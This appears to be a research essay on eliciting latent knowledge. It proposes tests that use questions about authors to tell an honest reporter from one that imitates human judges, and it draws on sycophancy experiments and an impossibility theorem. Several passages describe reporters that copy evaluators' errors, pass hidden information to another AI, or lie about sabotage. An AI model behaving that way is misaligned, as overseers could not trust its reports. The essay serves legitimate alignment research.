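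Selecting texts this way also changes the mix of authors. Flekova's readers mistook men for women more often than the reverse, so the texts they judged correctly would include too many by women. Canavan and colleagues found that two kinds of unsupervised probe did significantly worse on maths problems when all the training solutions were correct than when half were. The researchers in this experiment know the true answers, so they can balance the set by removing texts.

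Friedl and colleagues call a system "robustly capable" if it gives the answer that earns the most reward under any change in circumstances, and they prove a theorem about such systems for each kind of training. If the labels contain mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will simulate the evaluator who made them. If all the labels are correct but the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any of the robustly capable systems may produce a simulator instead of an honest system. Training on a few hundred labels doesn't guarantee a robustly capable system, so the theorems don't settle what the experiment would find.

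Real training can stop well short of perfect imitation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper on weak models as teachers, measured how often students agreed with their teachers' wrong answers. Larger students did so less often. But when the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it began to fit the teacher's errors. Researchers should therefore score an author reporter throughout training, because it might start close to a direct translator and end close to a human simulator.

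The paper warns that its results may be too optimistic, because future models may imitate people's errors more easily than its student models imitated the errors of small language models. The author experiment would test this because people supply its labels.

A reporter that scores 27% might also have lost the information about authors during training. To check, researchers can use the true answers to fit a linear probe to the trained reporter's activations. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* did this on a set of language tasks. On average, probes were right 72% of the time when fitted to the original models and 78% when fitted after training on weak labels. Training on poor labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations. If the same happened with authors, the reporter would still have the information even though it gave the readers' answer.

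### Other reporters that could produce these scores

The next table adds three other possible reporters to the direct translator and the human simulator. It shows how often each would be right on each group of texts, assuming independent mistakes.

| Reporter | Both right (240 texts) | Only the model right (160) | Only the readers right (60) | Both wrong (40) | Disagreement set | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
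| Direct translator | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 73% | 80% |
| Human simulator | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 60% |
| Samples from the readers' beliefs | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% | 52% |
| Simulates a better-informed reader | 100% | 38% | 100% | 0% | 55% | 72% |
| Learns the attribute from its training labels | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The reporter that samples from the readers' beliefs is a counterexample from the Alignment Research Center. It uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and picks each answer with the probability that a human judge would assign to it. Suppose readers are 60% sure of each answer and right 60% of the time. The reporter then gives their answer 60% of the time and the other answer 40% of the time, so it is right on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of texts.

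With 500 texts, researchers couldn't tell 52% from the 50% expected of a reporter that guesses at random. They could check how often the reporter being tested agrees with the readers, which would be 60% of the time instead of 50%. Repeating the question wouldn't expose the sampling, because the same text produces the same internal state and so the same choice. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the author's dog, might change that reporter's choice, while a direct translator's answer should stay the same.

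Ordinary training would usually eliminate this reporter because it matches only 60% of the readers' labels. It becomes a concern if researchers also reward answers that depend on the model's internal state, as several contest entrants proposed.

A reporter that simulates a better-informed reader is harder to rule out. Some entrants suggested training the reporter on a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objected that it might instead learn to imitate a judge somewhat better than any in the series, who would still miss some things. In the table, this imaginary reader looks up cues such as the hook turn, which corrects 60 of the 160 mistakes that only the readers made. The reporter gives the same answers as this reader, so it is right on those 60 texts and wrong on the other 100.

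The control is a second panel that includes native speakers of the relevant languages and has plenty of time and a search engine. Researchers need to show this panel only the 220 texts in the disagreement set. The 100 texts that this panel still gets wrong and the model gets right can distinguish the direct translator from a simulator of the panel. If the panel also used stylometric software and matched the model on every text, simulating it would give the same answers as direct translation, and no score could distinguish the two.

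ARC also considered labelling each training answer with the judge who gave it, so that the reporter would learn how answers change as judges improve. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried a similar method on one-digit addition. Their model had to say whether a user's answer was correct, and the reward for wrongly agreeing with the user varied. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, from 50% to 150% in training and 0% in the test.

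After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong sums. It accepted 21.6% with correct descriptions of the evaluator and 47.6% with shuffled descriptions. These are averages over nine training runs that differed only in random seed. The model learned to follow the description in six of the runs and remained sycophantic in the other three.

ARC expected a model trained this way to behave badly when given a judge that could never have appeared in its training data. The six successful runs are mild evidence against that, although 0% is not far from 50% and the task is very simple. The result also doesn't show that the model reports what it knows. A perfectly strict evaluator of addition is always right, so simulating that evaluator and telling the truth produce the same answers. To test a reporter on facts about authors, researchers could label answers as coming from "a reader in a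 hurry" or "a linguist with a search engine". If the answer about the same author changed with the label, the reporter would be simulating readers. The three failed runs are a reason to train several reporters, since the result of a single run might depend on its random seed.

Researchers could easily mistake a reporter that has learned the attribute from its training labels for a direct translator. If it is right 73% of the time on every kind of text, it gets the same score as the direct translator on the disagreement set. Labels alone can teach that accuracy, as they did for Flekova's word-counting program. The two reporters differ on the 40 texts that the readers and the model both get wrong, where the direct translator is wrong every time and the other reporter is right on about 29.

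A reporter could also combine what the model already knew with what it learned from the labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that is right 60% of the time could learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and reach 75%. The paper treats the two models' knowledge as complementary and studies, in 12 pairs of models, whether the similarity between the two predicts the student's gain. In the author experiment, a reporter that scored well above the model's own 80% on all texts would probably have learned something about authors during training.

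Using few training examples limits how much a reporter can learn this way. Researchers should also train a word-counting program on the same labels. If the program does as well as the reporter on the disagreement set, the labels alone could explain the result. A stricter test would leave one attribute out of training. A reporter trained on questions about age and location can't have learned to identify native language from its labels, so correct answers about native language would have to come from information already in the model. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the reporter's training might not have carried over to the new question.

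ARC thought that a reporter might switch between direct translation and human simulation depending on how the predictor represents the information. A reporter that agreed with the model on half the disagreement set and with the readers on the other half would score about 50%. With 220 texts, that score is hard to distinguish from the 45% and 55% of two other reporters in the table. Scoring each group of texts separately would distinguish them, because the mixed reporter would be right on all 240 texts that everyone gets right and on about half of each group in the disagreement set. Researchers should also compare scores by attribute and by type of cue, because the reporter might translate directly when the evidence is a phrase like "hook turn" and imitate readers when the evidence is stylistic.

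### Confounds and controls

*Truesight* proposes a benchmark, TruesightBench, that includes controls for many of the ways this experiment could go wrong. Its author didn't expect to work on it for at least a year, and no finished version seems to have appeared since. The proposal deliberately leaves out whether models reveal their inferences in ordinary conversation, and it includes human readers only "where budget permits". The benchmark would provide texts and a measure of what the model can infer, but researchers would have to add the readers' answers and the trained reporter.

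Some texts state the attribute. Nine hurried readers might all miss the words "as a German engineer" near the end of a long message, and that text would then enter the disagreement set even though the model had inferred nothing. TruesightBench would remove biographies, signatures and other lines in which authors identify themselves, in addition to making versions with names masked.

Readers and the reporter should see the same version. Several contest entrants proposed hiding part of the input from the reporter, hoping it could no longer simulate a human. ARC replied that a human simulator could still guess what the person had seen.

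TruesightBench would also shuffle sentences, standardise punctuation and capital letters, and compare texts by the same author in different genres, such as an email and an essay. If the model gives a different native language for the essay than for the email, it may be responding to the genre. This experiment should use shuffling and standardising more carefully, because they could remove the evidence that makes the model more accurate than the readers.

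Recruiting authors solves most of the problem of memorised texts, although *Truesight* leans towards public collections. Researchers could also practise on invented authors, though the experiment itself would still need real ones. The *SynthPAI* page from AIMS, a research group at Stanford, provides 18 models' individual answers to questions about 294 invented authors. Researchers could use these answers to practise measuring how much different models' mistakes overlap before paying for human readers.

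Refusals can make a direct translator look like a human simulator. If it declined to answer 30% of the questions in the disagreement set and researchers counted the refusals as errors, its score would fall from 73% to 51%. Researchers should report refusals separately and use forced choice to reduce them. TruesightBench would also check whether the program that reads the answers fails more often for some groups of authors than for others.

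The prompt could also reveal the readers' opinion. In the maths tests by Canavan and colleagues, a character's endorsement of one solution lowered accuracy much more than extra punctuation or a change of tense did. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2 for most of them. A prompt for the author experiment should therefore never mention what other people guessed. Otherwise a reporter might copy the readers' answer from the prompt without having learned to simulate them.

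Finally, some authors give false information about themselves. If 5% of the recorded answers were wrong at random, the direct translator's measured score on the disagreement set would fall from 73% to 70% and the human simulator's would rise from 27% to 30%, which still leaves a wide gap. These errors matter more among the texts that the readers and the model both seem to get wrong. That group starts with only 40 texts, and about 12 of the 240 that both got right would move into it. Researchers should therefore confirm the authors' details in this group before using it to identify a reporter that learned from its labels.

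## How far a result on author questions would carry over

If a reporter passed the experiment and gave the model's own answer on texts that most readers get wrong, the result would cover only one model and one kind of question. Developers would want to know whether the same training would also produce honest answers about whether a plan is safe or a program has a hidden flaw. Those answers could not be checked against a registration form, as answers about authors can.

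### Why author questions look like a natural test

Wen and colleagues come closest to making the case for author questions. They call models "strongly superhuman" at their blog task and explain in a footnote that they wanted to study how far pretrained models already have this ability, not to improve it. This sets the task apart from most others. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that natural cases of models withholding what they know are limited, so researchers construct them, and that a constructed case is useful only if the model knows more than its overseer.

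The bloggers also stated their own gender, so guesses can be checked against it. At the two cents per guess that Flekova and colleagues paid, nine human guesses on each of 500 texts would cost $90. Paying careful readers fairly would cost many times more, but still little by the standards of AI research.

Author questions would also fill a gap in existing tests. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs first among the features that a model might find more salient than truth. Their experiments used other features, such as political leaning or a fictional character's endorsement, but none used mistakes that real people had made about the test questions.

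Harris and colleagues write that the gap between the two reporters already looks "empirical rather than purely theoretical". Part of their evidence is that unsupervised probes find information about truth in models' activations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) dispute this reading in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proving that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, can satisfy the consistency condition that a leading method of this kind relies on. Even a probe that did find the truth would show only that a model has information it doesn't output, not that it outputs what people would believe instead, which author questions could show.

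None of these papers proposes using author questions to tell a direct translator from a human simulator. That use is an inference from what they report, and most of the objections below are inferences from comparing the author task with the vault.

### Most readers are unsure

People who judge a blogger's sex from one post are mostly guessing, and their random errors give a human simulator nothing definite to copy. In the diamond case, by contrast, a flawless false video leaves the viewer certain of a wrong answer.

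Friedl and colleagues make a distinction that makes this objection more precise. They call an evaluator's mistake learnable if the system's best guess about what the evaluator will say differs from its best guess about the truth. If the mistakes are unpredictable, honest answers may still earn the most reward. Training on labels that are right 54% of the time, with random errors, therefore still rewards true answers slightly more than false ones. A reporter that stayed honest after such training would have resisted very little pressure to answer dishonestly.

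Wen's results are weak evidence that confident human errors do more damage. The table shows how accurate Llama models were with true labels and with labels from GPT-4o, a chat model trained on human ratings.

| Task | True labels | GPT-4o's labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a blogger | 80.5% | 77.0% | 3.5 points |
| Whether a maths solution is correct | 78.1% | 75.1% | 3.0 points |
| Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 10.1 points |

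The loss is largest on the task built from false beliefs that people hold confidently. This is only a hint, because nobody checked whether GPT-4o's errors were those misconceptions.

Researchers can answer the objection by using texts that trigger a shared stereotype, like the posts by the 16-year-old boy. Such texts are rare in an ordinary sample. In the mixture of easy and misleading texts that roughly fits Flekova's data, 14% of texts are misleading, and each reader has a 20% chance of judging a misleading one correctly. At least eight readers out of nine would then be wrong on about 61 texts in every 1,000, and the model would get some of those wrong too. Researchers would therefore have to collect several thousand texts or commission ones that don't fit the stereotype of their author's group.

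If the stereotype is wrong for every commissioned text, a reporter can score perfectly by giving the opposite of the obvious answer. The test therefore also needs texts for which the stereotype is right.

The original problem also includes cases where people are uncertain. The Alignment Research Center notes that once people think tampering is plausible, the camera footage leaves many facts open, including whether anyone has tampered. It worries that if people can't tell which answer is right, a reporter trained to be useful to another AI could choose its answers to pass that AI hidden information. A study of author questions on which readers are split would give some evidence about reporters in that position, but not about reporters answering people who are sure.

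### The concepts are human ones

"Female" and "from Melbourne" are ordinary phrases that are common in a model's training data. Christiano and colleagues worried that translating a predictor's strange concepts could be more complex than imitating a person, but the translation is probably simple for a writer's sex. Author questions therefore leave out the translation of strange concepts, which may be the hardest part of the problem, and this helps the direct translator.

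Friedl and colleagues leave it out as well. They assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and they admit that honesty is hard even to define without this assumption. It isn't clear what an honest answer would be to a question about something the system has no variable for.

The easy version is still worth studying because a failure on author questions should carry over further than a success. If training on people's answers produces a human simulator when translation takes one step, it's hard to see why the same training would do better when translation takes a thousand steps.

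The web is full of remarks about how men and women supposedly write, so a model can easily predict readers' mistakes about authors. Its training data contains much less about how people misjudge doctored security footage. If a reporter imitated readers on author questions, it might do so because these stereotypes are so well documented, which would weaken the argument above.

Researchers could make translation somewhat harder. A model might track something like "learned English from American television", a category that includes people with different native languages and from different countries. To answer a question about native language or country, a reporter would have to combine that variable with others. This would still be much easier than translating a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

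### The model has nothing to gain

An AI that had sabotaged a system might benefit from hiding the sabotage, whereas no model benefits from hiding that a blogger is a woman. Friedl and colleagues list incentives to deceive among the reasons the problem is hard, but add that a model without such incentives can also fail to generalise honestly.

In the vault story, the human simulator gives the wrong answer because its training never penalised that answer, not because it wants the diamond stolen. Author questions can test for this kind of failure even though a model has no motive to lie about authors. The lack of a motive does limit what a success would show, since a model could answer every author question correctly and still lie about its own sabotage.

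*Truesight* suggests that training on ratings may have taught chat models that announcing someone's demographics is rude. This could make a model evade questions about a writer's age but freely answer questions about a diamond, and a failure with that cause would be weak evidence about other subjects. Researchers can largely avoid the problem by starting from a base model.

### The knowledge consists of odds

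The vault's predictor has inferred that the thief took the diamond, whereas a model that reads a blog post has at best inferred that the writer is probably a man. If the model assigns 55% to "male", answering just "male" seems to overstate its confidence.

By Friedl's definition, "male" would be the honest answer because it is the most probable one. Friedl chose this definition partly because chat models normally assert facts rather than list probabilities, and says that other readings of a question would need other definitions. Friedl also proves that a sufficiently capable honest system always tells the truth when its observations settle the answer with certainty. A blog post hardly ever settles the writer's sex, so even a perfectly honest reporter will get some authors wrong, and its accuracy does not measure its honesty.

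The obvious remedy is to ask the reporter for probabilities, just as *Language Models Model Us* already treats the model's probabilities as its prediction. This also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose that women wrote 55% of the texts that the model treats as similar to a certain post, and that 90% of readers say "female". The direct translator and the human simulator would both give "female" as a one-word answer, so the post would not distinguish them. If asked for a probability, the direct translator would answer 55% and the human simulator 90%.

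The table gives the average Brier score of each statement on posts like this one. Lower is better.

| Reporter's statement | Scored against the true answers | Scored against readers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 55% likely to be female | 0.495 | 0.425 |
| 90% likely to be female | 0.740 | 0.180 |

Scoring against the truth rewards reporting the model's own probability that the author is female, while scoring against readers' answers rewards reporting the share of readers who would say "female". The choice of labels therefore affects which of the two reporters scores better, even on posts where the readers' most common answer is right.

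Friedl and colleagues explain why scores like this don't solve the general problem. These scores require the true outcome and reward a forecaster for honesty when it is being scored, but developers want a system that remains honest when nobody is scoring it.

### The truth can be looked up

The experiment depends on having checkable answers about authors, and developers don't have checkable answers in the hard case. If they could look up whether a plan was safe, they could train on the true answers and wouldn't need to worry about which reporter they had.

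Wen and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they moved from blog posts to a full chatbot. They used their method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it did as well as a version trained on human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. But those scores came from another model that rates replies, because there was no record of which replies were truly good.

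Researchers can answer part of the objection by keeping the true attributes out of training and using them only for scoring. The reporter then learns under the same conditions as one in the hard case.

Even when the labels are hidden, however, the model has already learned from similar information in its earlier training. People constantly state their own age, sex and home town online. By learning to predict the words after "I'm a 34-year-old", a model learned from the truth about authors, or at least from what they say about themselves. For a question that no human can answer, such as whether some new kind of plan is safe, the training text contains only what people believed. A base model has therefore had unusually good practice at putting true facts about authors into words, and this may be the most important way in which author questions are too easy.

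Researchers could measure how much this matters by comparing attributes that writers often state, such as age, with ones they rarely state, such as being left-handed or the eldest child. If reporters stayed honest about the often-stated attributes but gave answers closer to readers' guesses on the rarely stated ones, that would be a bad sign for questions whose answers nobody has ever written down. The comparison would work only for rarely stated attributes that the model can infer.

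### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Experiments may still be worthwhile, because a method without that guarantee could still produce an honest system.

They describe the situation with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and different kinds of node stand for facts, decisions and rewards. In a diagram for author questions, the writer's sex influences the text. The model and the reader both receive the text, the reader forms a judgment, and the model is rewarded if its answer matches that judgment. No arrow runs directly from the writer's sex to the judgment, because the reader can't see the writer's sex. In one of their own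 examples, which has the same structure, a drone and its operator receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone can interpret them.

The proof for correct feedback is short:

1. In training, the evaluator is always right, so "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator believes" earn full reward for the same answers.
2. Imagine a system that follows the evaluator's beliefs perfectly in every situation. Its training record is flawless.
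3. Assume that the training method might produce any system with a flawless record. Then it might produce this one.
4. In a new situation where the evaluator is wrong, this system repeats the error.

Several of the paper's assumptions make the problem easier than it is. It assumes that the system and the developers share all their concepts, that the system is never mistaken about what it observes, and that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, which Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic. If honesty can't be guaranteed under these assumptions, it can't be guaranteed under harder conditions.

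Most of the argument, however, depends on the assumption in step 3. Real training methods do not treat all flawless systems alike. Gradient descent reaches some solutions far more readily than others, and an honest system might be among the easier ones to reach. The paper's definition allows for this, because it calls a method indifferent between two systems if the method may produce either "for all the developers know". The theorem is therefore partly about the developers' ignorance, which experiments can reduce.

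Suppose researchers trained ten reporters on texts that readers judge correctly, and all ten turned out to be direct translators. The theorem would still hold, but developers would have modest evidence that this method favours honest reporters on this kind of question. Ten out of ten is compatible with a method that produces a human simulator about a quarter of the time, and it would take about 30 direct translators in a row to bring that figure below 10%.

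How reassuring such a result would be depends on the standard. The Alignment Research Center wants a method that works in the worst case, and no number of successes can establish that a method does. In the comments on the announcement by Wen and colleagues, apparently one of the paper's authors tells a reader that the method is aimed at an "average-case" version of the problem. Questions about authors also belong to the average-case version.

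The theorem also applies only to training that depends on a model's behaviour, so it does not cover methods that reward a model according to its activations. Friedl and colleagues suggest developing such methods. They also call for experiments, including studies of whether honesty learned on easy questions extends to hard ones. The author experiment would be one such study.

They write "evaluation simulator" instead of "human simulator" because the evaluator needn't be a person, and this points to a limit that the author experiment can't easily avoid. The experiment checks answers against a form that the writer filled in. A reporter that had learned to predict what people put on forms would pass, since forms are nearly always right about sex and native language. Nobody could tell from that result how the reporter would answer a question for which there is no form.

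Dating profiles might help, because some users give a false age. If researchers verified the real ages, they could see whether a reporter gave the age it inferred or the age such a person would claim.

### Other possible tests

Other kinds of questions could be used instead of author questions, and each is less open to some of these objections. The entries for chess and retinal photographs are based on general knowledge of those fields, because the research on honest reporting described so far doesn't use either.

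| Test | Who knows more | Can researchers check the truth? | Are people confidently wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author attributes | The model, for some attributes and readers | Yes, from records | On texts that trigger a stereotype |
| Common misconceptions | The model, compared with the average person | Yes, from reference works | Yes, by design |
| School maths solutions | Neither, if the person is careful | Yes | Rarely |
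| Chess endgames | The chess program | Yes, exactly, for positions with up to seven pieces | Sometimes |
| A patient's sex from a photograph of the retina | The image model | Yes, from medical records | No, specialists can only guess |
| Planted secrets | The model, because researchers trained the secret into it | Yes, researchers chose it | No, people simply don't know |

Common misconceptions are the strongest rival to author questions, because people really believe the wrong answers. But any good encyclopedia has the right answers, so a reporter that imitated a person with an encyclopedia would look honest, as it would on the hook turn. Author questions avoid this problem when a text's only clues to its author are its commas and function words, because no reference work reveals who wrote it.

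Neural networks can often tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, but eye specialists can only guess. Most blog posts pose the same difficulty. Tumour scans might work better, because a radiologist can be confident but wrong, and a biopsy can show the correct diagnosis.

Planted secrets give researchers the most control, but Cywiński and colleagues had to choose the false answers themselves, so their test can't show what ordinary training on people's judgments would produce.

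Chess is the best answer to the objection about human concepts. A program that has learned by playing itself may represent a position in ways that no player has a word for, and a reporter would have to turn that into "White wins" or "it's a draw". Players were also confident for more than a century that a lone knight could usually hold out against two bishops, until a computer database in the 1980s showed that the bishops generally win. A training method that produced direct translators for both chess endgames and author questions would have worked with unfamiliar concepts as well as familiar ones, though in both cases researchers could look up the truth.
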